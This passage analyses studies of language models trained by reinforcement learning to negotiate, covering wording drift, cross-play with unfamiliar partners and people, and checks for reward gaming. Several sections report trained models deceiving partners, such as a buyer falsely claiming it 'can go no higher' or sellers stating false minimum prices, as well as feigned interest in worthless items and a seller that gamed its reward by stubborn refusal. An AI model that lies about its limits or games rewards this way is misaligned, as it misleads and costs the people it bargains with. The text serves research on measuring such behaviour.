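Tabacof and Joglekar trained the models using GRPO with a KL penalty of weight 0.04. Each training step used 128 negotiations, eight for each of 16 scenarios. They trained every model size at the same standard learning rate for 104 steps. In separate runs, they trained every size at three times that rate and tested the seller after 56 steps. They also trained the 2.3B model at ten times the standard rate, again testing after 56 steps.

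Each seller was tested in 1,152 negotiations, covering 64 random scenarios for each of nine kinds of contract against each of two buyers. The buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, had not taken part in training. One kind of contract, a used-car sale, was also new to the sellers. The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as −0.3.

| Seller | Untrained | Standard rate, 104 steps | Triple rate, 56 steps |
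|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

The 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate scored 0.473. As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504, slightly below the untrained 12B model.

At the standard rate, the gains over the untrained model are statistically significant for every size except 2.3B. The tests account for the choice of scenarios but not for random variation between training runs, because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once. A second run with the same settings might have produced a different score or different wording habits.

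### Openings

Tabacof and Joglekar counted how often a seller's turns began with the same words. For the used-car sale, they also counted how often the seller opened as if it were the buyer.

| Measure | Seller | Untrained | Standard rate | Triple rate | Ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that begin "I appreciate" | 2.3B | 16.1% | not reported | 17.5% | 53.4% |
| Turns that begin with the seller's most common three words | 12B | not reported | 37.6% | 39.6% | not trained |
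| Turns that begin with the seller's most common three words | 31B | not reported | 14.4% | 30.3% | not trained |
| Car sales opened in the buyer's voice | 2.3B | 87.5% | 66.4% | 100.0% | 37.5% |
| Car sales opened in the buyer's voice | 12B | 46.9% | 76.6% | 61.7% | not trained |
| Car sales opened in the buyer's voice | 31B | 27.3% | 14.1% | 78.1% | not trained |

The 31B seller used its most common opening in about twice as large a share of its turns at the triple rate as at the standard rate. Its three most common openings together covered 63.7%. Part of the difference comes from shorter games, which took 7.3 turns at the triple rate, counting both sides, compared with 10.7 at the standard rate. If the seller wrote half of the turns, it used its most common opening about 0.8 times per game at the standard rate and 1.1 times at the triple rate. That is a rise of roughly 45%, compared with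 a 110% rise in the opening's share of turns.

The other sizes give little support for a link between the triple rate and repetition. The 12B seller was more repetitive than the 31B seller at both rates, and tripling the rate changed the 12B seller's figure by only two points. The 2.3B seller barely changed until the rate reached ten times the standard. It's also unclear whether training made the 12B and 31B models' openings more or less varied, because there are no figures for the untrained models.

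A message with a stock opening can still be specific. In one car sale, the 12B seller trained at the triple rate wrote "I really appreciate you being willing to keep the Premium interior", then accepted the buyer's price on condition that the deal included a service plan and accessories. In 54.1% of its closing turns, the 31B seller at the triple rate named the concession it was trading, compared with 18.0% for the 12B seller. This is narrowing by the earlier definitions, because the sellers still wrote ordinary English that a new buyer could understand.

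The buyer's-voice openings look more serious, since a seller that talks like a buyer has confused the two roles. The detector flagged the 31B seller for this in 100 of 128 car sales at the triple rate, 18 at the standard rate and 35 before training. But the detector seems unreliable. It also flagged most openings by the untrained 2.3B and 4.5B models, and 57.8% of those by Claude Sonnet 5. Among the 2.3B sellers, it flagged the one trained at ten times the standard rate least often, though that seller's messages were the most obviously broken. Tabacof and Joglekar consider it the weaker of their two style measures and use it only to compare sellers of the same size.

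### The stray bracket

The 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate also failed to keep its messages separate from its formal offers. It started a second copy of its JSON inside the message, and in 91.6% of its turns a stray "[" or "[]" reached the buyer. The fragment contained no price or other term, so the seller wasn't revealing its offer early or passing on a hidden signal. The seller also sent 131 unfilled placeholders over its 1,152 negotiations, including "specializing in [mention your specialty]".

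By the definitions used earlier, the brackets are structural drift, and the reward did almost nothing to discourage them. The penalty applied only when the software couldn't read a turn, which happened in 2.8% of this seller's turns. At a weight of 0.05, the average penalty was about 0.0014 points per negotiation. Even if every turn had been unreadable, the penalty would have been only 0.05, about equal to this seller's gain over the untrained model.

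Liu and colleagues punished format errors much more heavily. If their buyer broke the required format, the negotiation ended at once with a reward of −1, the lowest possible. Offers above the buyer's budget received the same penalty and almost disappeared within the first few training iterations. Even a harsh penalty wouldn't stop a stray bracket in the message unless the software treated it as an error.

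### Why repetition paid, or cost nothing

The seller trained at ten times the standard rate gained by refusing to concede. Before training, the 2.3B model closed 93.9% of its negotiations, at an average value of 0.469. After training, it closed only 87.6%, but at an average of 0.582. Each lost deal lowered its score by about 0.77 points, because it gave up 0.469 and took the 0.3 penalty. Averaged over all its negotiations, the lost deals lowered its score by about 0.05 points and the better terms raised it by about 0.10. In the negotiations that failed, the seller repeated one refusal on all twelve of its turns. Almost all of its overall gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers.

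The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained against a frozen copy went through a similar phase. Between training iterations 12 and 20, it kept insisting on very low prices, the seller kept refusing, and the agreement rate fell to its lowest level in training. Because a deadlock earned no reward, the buyer then learned to open a little higher, and the agreement rate recovered. In both experiments, repeating a demand worked only as long as enough partners gave in.

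Stock openings are different because a polite formula does no harm if it doesn't prolong the negotiation. The buyer doesn't remember earlier negotiations, so it can't tell that the seller opened the last thousand the same way. The buyer also reads the running list of terms, so a bland or clumsy message doesn't hide what the seller is offering. In the 2017 game, by contrast, messages were the only way to learn what the other side wanted.

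As under REINFORCE, a phrase that makes no difference to the deal can still spread by chance. Tabacof and Joglekar's version of GRPO rescales the scores within each group of eight attempts, so if four attempts score 0.60 and four score 0.62, the better four get roughly the same push as if the scores had been 0.40 and 0.80. If those four also happen to begin with "I appreciate", that phrase becomes more likely too. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that inputs whose attempts all scored nearly the same still produced sizeable updates with almost no useful information. A higher learning rate makes each chance push larger.

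The KL penalty should only weakly discourage such habits. At a weight of 0.04, the 2.3B seller's rise in "I appreciate" openings, about 0.37 nats per turn, adds only about 0.015 to the penalty each turn. Wang and colleagues argue that KL penalties, together with bonuses for varied output, cause template collapse when differences in reward are small. This is harder to accept for a penalty that pulls a seller back towards its starting model, because an untrained Gemma also adapts its messages to the contract.

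Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether the seller's prose affected the buyers. An early version of their test software deleted the seller's sentences before the buyer saw them, and correcting it changed some average scores by up to 0.4. But the correction also changed the time limit and the sampling settings, so the score differences don't show how much the sentences mattered.

### Checks that missed the repetition

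Before running the tests, Tabacof and Joglekar set checks to detect sellers gaming the reward. A seller's agreement rate should not fall while the value of its deals rises, its rate of unreadable turns should stay flat, and its negotiations should not run up to the turn limit. They also read five transcripts from each trained seller for each kind of contract.

The 31B seller trained at three times the standard rate passed all four checks. Every negotiation ended in a deal, no turn was unreadable, and the average negotiation was far from the limit. The two sides' combined value was higher than at the standard rate, 1.239 compared with 1.202. The first three checks do not depend on wording. Reading transcripts by hand could have caught the repeated openings, but a phrase that appears about once per negotiation looks normal in any single transcript. "I appreciate" was much easier to notice in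 the 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate, where it appeared nearly four times per negotiation.

After 56 steps, KL divergence was higher for the 31B seller at the triple rate (0.437), which passed all four checks, than for the 2.3B seller at ten times the standard rate (0.313), which failed three. A KL threshold low enough to stop the 2.3B seller would also have stopped the 31B seller, which had the highest score in the study. Some of the 31B seller's KL probably comes from its new strategy of naming an average of 6.2 contract terms in its first turn.

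The opening counts and the buyer's-voice detector came later. Tabacof and Joglekar had already seen similar repetition in the 12B seller at the triple rate and recorded it as a side effect of the training recipe. They disclose that they recorded it as a failure only after the 31B results came in, and only for the 31B seller.

The test prompts also differed slightly from the training prompts. During training, the seller's prompt grew only by the buyer's replies after the seller's first turn. In the tests, the software repeated the full history, the current offer and the format instructions on every turn. A fragile model might handle that change badly, which could explain some of the 2.3B seller's stray brackets. But the other trained sellers faced the same change, and Tabacof and Joglekar report no comparable leak from any of them.

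## Deception, bluffing and pressure

A stock opening phrase does the other side little harm, but a false statement can cost it money. Training reinforces a bluff that wins a better price just as it reinforces a sensible offer. Trained negotiators bluff in published games, but the evidence that training causes this is much weaker, because untrained models also bluff and most studies track prices instead of messages.

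### Five bargaining tactics

A message is deceptive if it states or implies something false, the sender has the true information, and the sender stands to gain if the other side believes it. This definition doesn't require guessing what a model intends. It excludes mistakes such as mentioning a fourth hat that doesn't exist, which usually ruins the deal for both players.

The simplest form of deception is lying about values, as when a buyer with $56 to spend writes "I only have $30". Feigned interest means asking for something the sender doesn't value in order to give it up later as if that were a concession. False finality means calling an offer final when the sender would concede more.

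Emotional pressure is an attempt to make the other side feel pity, guilt or fear. It isn't always deceptive, because the story behind it may be true. Honest hard bargaining includes very low opening offers, slow concessions, and threats to walk away that the sender would carry out. A buyer with $56 who opens at $10 hasn't lied, because they haven't claimed anything about the most they would pay.

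People disagree about which of these tactics are manipulative. On a false-belief view, manipulation means getting someone to act on something untrue. On a pressure view, it means playing on someone's feelings or rushing them instead of giving them reasons that bear on the deal. So a true hard-luck story can be manipulative, and a calm lie about a budget isn't, though it is still a lie. On a convention view, whether a tactic is manipulative depends on what both sides accept as part of the game. People who haggle expect "that's my best offer" to be a bluff and discount it, so it isn't manipulative.

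| Tactic | False-belief view | Pressure view | Convention view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about values | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Disputed |
| Feigned interest | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Usually acceptable |
| False finality | Manipulative | Only if it rushes the other side | Usually acceptable |
| Emotional pressure | Only if the story is false | Manipulative | Disputed |
| Honest hard bargaining | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Acceptable |

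The view that bluffing is an accepted convention of negotiation fits language models badly, because a convention protects only negotiators who know it. The frozen partner model in the 2017 experiment had learned to bargain from crowd workers who, according to Lewis and colleagues, were generally honest, so its training gave it little basis for discounting the other side's claims.

### What a transcript can establish

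If researchers record each player's private values, they can check a statement such as "I only have $30". The model's hidden reasoning can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. If that reasoning includes a $56 budget just before the model claims a limit of $30, the model hadn't lost track of the number. The absence of a plan to deceive is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the reasoning may not include everything that shaped the message.

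Feigned interest is harder to establish. The sender's values and the record of the game can show that it asked for an item worthless to it and then conceded that item, but it might have asked out of indifference. Telling the two apart requires either reasoning in which the player plans the concession or a count of how often this pattern occurs over many games.

The way to test a claim of finality depends on its wording. "I can go no higher" describes the sender's budget, which researchers can look up. "This is my final offer" is a claim about the sender's next move, which never comes if the other side accepts. A researcher who has the model can replace the acceptance with a refusal and sample the sender's next turn a few hundred times. If the sender usually improves its offer, the claim was false. Counting phrases can't show this, so the rise from 2% to 43% in "firm" and "final offer" messages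 in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* could consist of bluffs, kept promises or both.

A transcript also shows whether a message appeals to pity or fear, but not whether the appeal changed the other side's decision.

### The worthless books

Lewis and colleagues report that their models "learnt to deceive", and illustrate this with a negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball. The agent, which used both reward training and look-ahead, values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. Its human partner values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

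The agent opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." This would give the agent 10 points and the person 2. The person refuses, writing that the ball won't give them anything. The agent then asks for only the hats and offers the rest, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 and the person 6.

The agent lost nothing by giving up the books, since both of its proposals were worth 10 points to it. For the person, the offer improved from 2 points to 6. Without that apparent concession, they might have held out for one of the hats, which would have given them 8 points and the agent 5.

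The agent never wrote anything false. Its request for the books only implied that it wanted them. The person made the only false statement about a value, though they may have meant that the 2 points the ball was worth to them weren't enough. A program that checked each statement against the private values would flag only the person.

The game doesn't show that the agent planned the concession. The books were worth nothing to it, so it lost nothing by including them in its demand, and "everything else" is a common phrase in this game. The models also wrote no hidden reasoning that could be checked for a plan. The look-ahead produces useful evidence because it predicts a score for each of ten candidate messages. If a plain request for the hats was among the candidates and had a lower predicted score than the greedy opening, the agent chose the greedy opening because it expected to gain from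 it. Lewis and colleagues didn't publish those scores.

Look-ahead also makes it hard to tell whether reward training led the models to feign interest in items. Lewis and colleagues point out that a model imitating mostly honest people is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, but that look-ahead can still choose one if it predicts a high score. They found "numerous cases" of feigned interest but gave no count. To show that reward training increased it, they would have needed to compare how often the imitation model and the reward-trained model, both without look-ahead, asked for a worthless item and later gave it up.

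In another of their games, the agent won by the same score without bluffing. The pool held one book, one hat and three balls, and the balls were worthless to the agent. It offered them to the person in exchange for the book and hat. The person refused and asked for the book, and the agent repeated its terms in slightly different words. The person, who valued each ball at 2, took the three balls and scored 6 to the agent's 10. The agent bargained hard, but it was open about what it wanted from its first message.

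### False messages in GPT-3.5's games

In their self-play experiment, Liao and colleagues found that the share of messages GPT-4 marked as false or contradictory fell from 27% to 6% in own-score games and from 24% to 4% in combined-score games. They contrast this with the 2017 result and suggest that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when the players' interests partly conflict.

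The two results concern different behaviour, because the agent that asked for the worthless books would have passed GPT-4's check. Lewis and colleagues published no rate of deception, so their results don't show whether it increased.

GPT-3.5's rate may have fallen because it made fewer mistakes, not because it lied less. Players with a combined score gain nothing by lying to each other, so nearly all of the 24% must have been mistakes. If own-score players made mistakes just as often, lies told for gain account for only about 3 of their 27 percentage points. After training, the gap between the two games was 2 points. This estimate is rough because the two games may lead to different numbers of mistakes, but it suggests that strategic lying did not fall much.

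The filter that chose the training games was also more likely to remove mistakes than lies. A proposal that contradicts the agreement usually causes a mismatch, which scores zero, so the filter drops the game. A player who lies about the ball and wins it scores higher, so the filter is more likely to keep that game.

GPT-4 gave one yes-or-no answer covering lies about values, impossible divisions and broken agreements, so the 92% agreement that Liao and colleagues found when they labelled messages by hand applies only to the combined label. Asking GPT-4 for three separate answers would show whether lies about values fell along with the mistakes.

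### The cologne buyer

The clearest claim that training teaches persuasion comes from Liu and colleagues, whose Qwen3 buyer practised against a frozen copy of its starting model. A completed deal earns

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *C* is the seller's cost and *P* is the price. Liu and colleagues clip the result to between −1 and 1. When a deal can benefit both sides, *R* is simply the buyer's share of the surplus. A game without a deal earns 0. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, every deal scores −1 after clipping, because the seller never accepts less than its cost. The buyer then does best to leave. Liu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the training had no explicit term to keep the buyer's wording close to the starting model's.

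Liu and colleagues divide the 60 training iterations into four phases. In the first three, the buyer made low opening offers (up to iteration 12), negotiations deadlocked (12 to 20), and then the buyer opened slightly higher and made more deals (20 to 30). From 30 to 60 its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of games still ended in a deal. They call this last phase "Advanced Persuasion". Because low offers had failed before, they infer that the buyer had become better at persuading the seller.

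They then tested the buyer on 128 new products, with four negotiations for each.

| Buyer | Average reward | Games with a deal | Buyer's share of the surplus in deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 closed deals equally often, so the trained buyer's advantage came from lower prices. Its gain over the untrained model came from learning the rules and making better deals. The untrained buyer's agreement rate multiplied by its share of the surplus is about 0.18, but it lost most of that to penalties, for example by offering more than its budget in about 10% of games. Learning the rules was therefore worth roughly 0.16, and better deals were worth the remaining 0.6.

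### One seller, two conversations

Liu and colleagues infer persuasion from prices, agreement rates, game length and one pair of conversations. They do not measure the messages themselves.

In both conversations the buyer has $56 and wants the cologne listed at $70. The untrained buyer opens at $50. The seller asks for $60, and the buyer offers $56 and calls it "my max budget", which is true. The seller accepts, and the buyer gains nothing.

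The trained buyer asks for a price of $10 and adds "I'm really tight on budget." The seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, but the seller refuses and suggests $35. The buyer then offers $30 and writes "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts.

The buyer's claim that it can go no higher is false, and the buyer had the correct figure. Its hidden reasoning on that turn places $35 within its $56 budget and describes $30 as a "strong pressure point". In this pair of games, the trained buyer misstated its limit, while the untrained buyer stated it truthfully. A single pair can't show how common either behavior is.

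It's less clear that the buyer's words lowered the price. The seller had already named $30 in its first reply, before the buyer claimed to have reached its limit. When the buyer offered $25, the seller wrote in its hidden reasoning that it could accept, since the offer was above its cost, but would hold out for more profit. A seller like this one would probably have taken $30 from a buyer who simply kept offering it.

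The buyer's plea of a tight budget came almost word for word from its prompt. Liu and colleagues' instructions to the buyer include a sample reply for a $15 apple, which says the buyer is "tight on budget" and asks for a price of $10. The trained buyer made the same excuse and asked for the same price when negotiating for a $70 cologne. The untrained buyer had the same instructions but opened at $50, so training may have taught the model to reuse the sample. Retraining with different wording and a different price in the sample would show how much of the low opening came from it.

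Game length doesn't support the claim well either. Liu and colleagues write that games grew longer in the last phase, as the buyer talked the seller down over more turns. But their appendix shows that when a deal was possible, length peaked around iteration 20 and then settled at a lower level. Only games with no price that suited both sides stayed long.

One detail does favour persuasion. Before accepting $30, the seller wrote in its hidden reasoning that the buyer "has capped their offer at $30". The formal offer contained only the price, so the idea of a cap must have come from the message.

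The seller, which had received no bargaining training, also bluffed in this game. It wrote that it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. The starting model therefore already made false claims about its limits, at least as a seller. To show that training increased such claims, Liu and colleagues would need to count the buyer's before and after training.

### Begging and stubborn sellers

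Liu and colleagues also tested how buyers respond to emotional pressure. They added a paragraph to the frozen seller's instructions telling it to act desperate and beg for a better price on every turn. They report that general-purpose models showed "artificial empathy" towards this seller. However, GPT-5.4's average reward fell only from 0.40 to 0.38, while that of the trained buyer, which was supposed to resist begging, fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

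Another instruction told the seller to refuse almost every offer. Against this seller, the untrained buyer reached a deal in 0.8% of games, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning in 6.6%, and the trained buyer in 40%. This is the study's best evidence that the trained buyer can get a reluctant seller to agree, but it doesn't show whether the seller agreed because of the buyer's messages or its offers. The seller was also the same Qwen3 model the buyer had trained against, with a different paragraph in its prompt.

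### Separating words from prices

The rival explanation is that the buyer learned the seller's habits, which doesn't require persuasive language. Over 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, it played more than 30,000 games against one seller that never changed. It could have learned that this seller takes almost any price above its cost, roughly how a product's cost relates to its list price, and how many refusals to expect before the seller gives in.

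Prices alone can also mislead. Bergemann and colleagues advise their negotiators to signal a limit by making smaller and smaller concessions. They measure a buyer's concession as the share of its remaining room that it gives up. The cologne buyer gave up 33% when it went from $10 to $25 and 16% when it went from $25 to $30. A seller watching only the offers might have concluded that the buyer was close to its limit, although it could still have gone $26 higher.

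Because the seller is frozen, researchers could easily measure the effect of the buyer's wording. They could replay a game up to the buyer's last turn, keep the $30 offer, and sample the seller's answer 200 times with a message that keeps "I can go no higher" and 200 times with one that contains only "I offer $30". If the seller accepted 85% of the time after the first message and 70% after the second, the standard error of that gap would be about 4 percentage points, so the difference would be clear. Repeating this over a few hundred games would give the average effect of the wording.

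A scripted buyer could also test how much the trained buyer's language adds. It could copy the sample game's offers of 14%, 36% and 43% of the list price and send the same neutral sentence with each. If the script earned a reward close to 0.77, the trained buyer's language would be adding very little. Training a second buyer whose messages never reach the seller would take more compute, but it would show how much reward is available through prices alone.

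These tests would measure how well the buyer persuades this particular seller. A line that works because one model takes it literally is both persuasion and a learned habit, so results against other sellers matter too. The trained buyer earned only about half as much from a seller it hadn't practised against.

### Pressure in the instructions

From the start, the prompt in Bergemann and colleagues' experiments recommended "pressure tactics", aggressive opening offers and firm exits. A forceful message from one of their trained models could therefore come from the prompt, from the example games it learned to imitate, or from reward training.

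Their results also suggest that reward training doesn't necessarily make a negotiator tougher. Supervised training on filtered games between language models roughly doubled the share of the surplus that their Qwen3 models won, but the models closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then raised the agreement rate but reversed part of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues describe the first stage as teaching "hold out for good terms" and the second as teaching "close the deal". They attribute the conflict between these lessons to the reward, which gave the model no signal to distinguish walking away sensibly from accepting a bad deal.

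The measures they define cover prices, agreements and the number of rounds. One of them, the share of its limit that a buyer keeps back in its first offer, captures hard bargaining without reading the messages. It is 0.11 for the untrained cologne buyer's $50 opening and 0.82 for the trained buyer's $10 opening. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, the best negotiator opened aggressively and then conceded step by step. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest agreement rate, but numbers like these can't show whether it also bluffed in its messages.

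### A seller with three buyers

Several of the researchers behind the cologne experiment later trained the seller instead of the buyer, in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Their seller, a Qwen3 model of the same size, learned to bargain with three buyers in separate conversations. All three were frozen copies of the buyer that had learned to haggle in the earlier study. In their sample game, the seller can send seven messages in total, and no more than three to any one buyer.

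The item in that game costs the seller $18.75 and has a list price of $34.99. At the start of the bargaining, the seller writes to one buyer "I cannot accept less than list price", and to another "I cannot go below $34.99". Both claims are false, because its only instruction about a minimum was not to sell below cost. In its hidden reasoning, the seller describes the first counter-offer as a way "to push for profit". The first buyer, which had a budget of $38.37, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18. That buyer received the message and a formal offer of $34.99 together, so the game doesn't show which of them led to the increase.

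Liu and colleagues conclude that this seller improved its "persuasive bargaining skills", but the five measures they track during training describe rewards, deals and the choice of buyer. Choosing the right buyer could account for much of the improvement. In the sample game, one buyer's budget of $17.64 is below the seller's cost, and a deal with the buyer who has $25.83 could earn the seller a reward of at most 0.44. A deal with the richest buyer could earn the maximum of 1. Between training steps 30 and 72, the share of deals that went to the richest buyer rose from about 56% to 97%, and the seller's average share of the gap between cost and list price rose from about 15% to 68%.

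Measuring the false limits would take little extra work, because the game software already stores the seller's cost. A program could compare every claimed lowest price with that cost and report how often the two differ at each training step. It could also check whether buyers raise their offers more after a false limit than after the same formal offer with neutral wording.

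## Messages that work only on the training partner

A message that works on one frozen seller may fail on another, and a private code fails with anyone outside the pair that shares it. Cross-play, which matches a negotiator with partners it did not train with, is therefore the best test for pair-specific drift, because a new partner can rely only on the usual meanings of the words. Word counts and perplexity can miss a code made of ordinary English sentences, and the training score misses any code the partner has also learned.

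A lower score with an outsider doesn't prove that the language changed, because the outsider may bargain harder than the training partner, make mistakes, or walk away out of irritation.

### How much of the gap comes from training

To allow for such differences between partners, the starting model has to face both of them too. Let *T* be the trained model's average score and *S* the starting model's, with *f* for a familiar partner and *o* for an outsider. The gap that training added is

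(*T_f* − *T_o*) − (*S_f* − *S_o*).

The table applies this to published scores. Each pair of numbers gives the score with the familiar partner and then with the outsider.

| Negotiator | Familiar partner | Outsider | Before training | After training | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 agent, reward training (0 to 10) | Frozen copy | People | 5.4, 4.7 | 7.1, 4.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, own score (0 to 10) | Its own copy | People | 0.4, 0.8 | 5.8, 4.9 | 1.3 |
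| GPT-3.5, combined score (0 to 19) | Its own copy | People | 0.7, 4.6 | 12.1, 11.6 | 4.4 |
| 2.3B Gemma seller, ten times the standard learning rate (−0.3 to 1) | Buyer from the training family | Buyer from another family | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Cologne buyer (−1 to 1) | Frozen copy | GPT-5.4 | 0.01, −0.27 | 0.77, 0.41 | 0.07 |

In all five cases, training helped more against the familiar partner than against unfamiliar ones. Both a private code and tactics tuned to that partner's weaknesses would widen this gap, so the gap alone is not enough to distinguish them.

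How games fail can help show whether an outside partner misreads messages or is just tougher. If the partner misreads a message, both sides may think they have a deal and then enter conflicting divisions. If the partner is just tougher, games end in open refusal or on worse terms. Another check is to pair separately trained models, as in the Trust-and-Split experiments. This works best when both runs use the same settings, because the two models should then be about equally tough.

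### People and the 2017 agents

Lewis and colleagues had their four agents bargain with crowd workers. They told the workers that their partner was human, and few seemed to realise it was an agent. Broken English would probably have given the agents away.

| Agent | Average score against the person's | Score in deals only | Games with a deal | Pareto-optimal share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
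| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reward training | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Look-ahead only | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Reward training and look-ahead | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen copy but lowered it by 0.4 against people. In the games against people, the lost deals lowered the score by about 0.6 points per game, and slightly better terms in the remaining deals raised it by about 0.15.

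Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals to stubbornness. People often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent that wouldn't compromise, and the simulated partner did not behave this way. The deals that closed were no less efficient than before, which is also evidence against a language problem, though weaker than it seems, because an agent that holds out for everything it values tends to produce an efficient division.

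The pay may also have made it easy for testers to walk away. Workers who supplied the original dialogues earned $0.15 per game, plus $0.05 if they scored the maximum. If the testers worked on the same terms, one who expected to score six points lost no money by refusing a deal.

The published agreement rate doesn't separate people who walked away from people who thought they had a deal but entered a different division from their partner's. Lewis and colleagues also don't report testing the jointly updated pair with humans, so the best-known case of message drift has no cross-play result.

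### GPT-3.5 with human partners

Liao and colleagues invited 60 crowd workers to play against their models and collected 1,175 games. They tested the model from every other round of training. They paid workers by the point, at $0.20 per point in own-score games, so a worker who refused a six-point deal gave up $1.20.

Training raised the model's average score with people from 0.8 to 4.9 in own-score games and from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 in combined-score games. The share of games that ended in a deal also rose, though less than it did in games between copies of the model.

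| Result | Own score, with copy | Own score, with people | Combined score, with copy | Combined score, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a deal, before | 6.8% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Games with a deal, after ten rounds | 96.4% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal games, after ten rounds | 46.0% | 49.0% | 89.6% | 38.0% |

When the model negotiated with people, its own score rose almost entirely because it finished more games. Among games that ended in a deal, the correlation between rounds of training and score was −0.04 when it played people and 0.34 when it played a copy of itself. With more training, copies reached somewhat better deals with each other, but not with people.

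However, the own-score results show little sign of a private code. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives the share of deals that were efficient, which was about 64% with people and 48% between copies. If the copies had been exchanging information in a code that people could not read, their deals should have been more efficient than the deals with people.

The combined-score game gives more reason to suspect that the model's messages work only on its training partner. About 98% of deals between copies of the model were Pareto-optimal, compared with 59% of deals with people. But people may have skimmed the model's longer messages in this game, kept their own values vague, or made arithmetic mistakes. Any of these would lower efficiency even if every sentence kept its ordinary meaning.

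Play with people also got worse late in training. At its peak, the model averaged 11.6 points per game with people. Deals can average at most 15 points, so it must have reached a deal in at least 77% of those games. By the tenth round, it agreed with people in 64.0% of games, a drop of at least 13 percentage points, while two copies of the model still agreed 91% of the time.

Pair-specific drift would produce this pattern, but the difference is only about two standard errors, assuming roughly 100 human games per model. Liao and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of the failed games, which could show whether people misread the later models or just missed details in longer messages.

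The large added gap for this game in the first table has a different cause. Before training, the model scored 4.6 with people and 0.7 with its copy because people steered it away from errors, for example by suggesting what to propose. After training, the model no longer needed that help, so the advantage of playing with people disappeared.

### Models that began from example games

Liao and colleagues also ran self-play on models they had first fine-tuned on example games. Over the next three rounds, the model fine-tuned on the 2017 human dialogues scored between 5.3 and 6.2 with a copy of itself and between 4.8 and 5.7 with people. The gap never exceeded 0.7 points.

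The model that started from own-score games written by GPT-4 behaved less steadily. After two rounds of self-play, it scored 5.8 both with its copy and with people. After the third round, it scored 5.6 with its copy but only 3.6 with people, so a developer who tracked only the self-play score would have missed the large drop with people.

One bad round in one run is too little evidence to conclude that human examples keep the language from drifting and synthetic ones don't. The comparable combined-score model also learned from GPT-4's games, and in its third round it scored 10.5 with people and 10.8 with its copy. The results don't include the messages, so the cause of the bad round could equally be a new habit of refusing offers.

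### Entries that only a copy could match

The clearest failure in cross-play was in the strictly competitive game. Two copies' scores always cancel out in that game, so Liao and colleagues measured progress by having each round's model play 100 games against GPT-4. They found no significant improvement, even though the copies reached valid agreements with each other more and more often.

The cause was the inverted proposals described earlier, in which each copy entered the other side's share. Suppose the pool is three books, three hats and a ball, and the players agree that Ann gets the books and Ben gets the rest. The rules require Ann to enter three books and Ben to enter three hats and the ball. Two inverting copies swap these entries, and the totals still match the pool. But if Ann is a person and Ben is an inverting model, both enter three books. The entries then add up to six books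 and no hats, so both players score zero.

Neither player in such a game would have misread any messages, but a study that reported only the agreement rate with people, about 5%, would have looked like strong evidence of message drift.

Liao and colleagues conclude that self-play of this kind needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often by the intended route.

### A seller and two unfamiliar buyers

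Tabacof and Joglekar tested each seller against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, and Claude Sonnet 5, which doesn't. Each buyer played half of a seller's games, so readers can calculate the seller's score against each buyer from its average score and the difference between its two scores.

| Seller | Against GPT-5.6-Terra | Against Claude Sonnet 5 | Difference |
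|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.051 |
| 2.3B, standard rate, 104 steps | 0.46 | 0.38 | +0.079 |
| 2.3B, triple rate | 0.48 | 0.44 | +0.032 |
| 2.3B, ten times the rate | 0.56 | 0.39 | +0.175 |
| 31B, triple rate | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.002 |

The seller trained at ten times the standard rate gained 0.112 against Terra but changed by −0.012 against Sonnet 5, with an interval that includes zero. The seller trained at three times the standard rate improved against both buyers. Averaged over both buyers, the two sellers were statistically indistinguishable, so the averages alone would have hidden this difference.

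Tabacof and Joglekar attribute this to overfitting to the training buyers, which rewarded the seller for refusing to concede. The seller and buyers can't have developed a shared code, because the buyers were frozen. The study includes only one buyer from each family, so the split may reflect something particular to Terra rather than its family resemblance to the training buyers.

Repetitive wording did not predict this kind of failure. The 31B seller at the triple rate used stock openings but scored almost the same against both buyers. It beat its starting model by 0.080 over all nine kinds of contract, but by only 0.006 in the car sale, which it had not seen in training.

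Claude Sonnet 5 and Terra have never trained together, so they provide a baseline. As a seller, Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against itself and 0.513 against Terra. Terra scored 0.503 against itself and 0.504 against Sonnet 5. At least in this game, a copy of the same model is evidently not an easier opponent by default.

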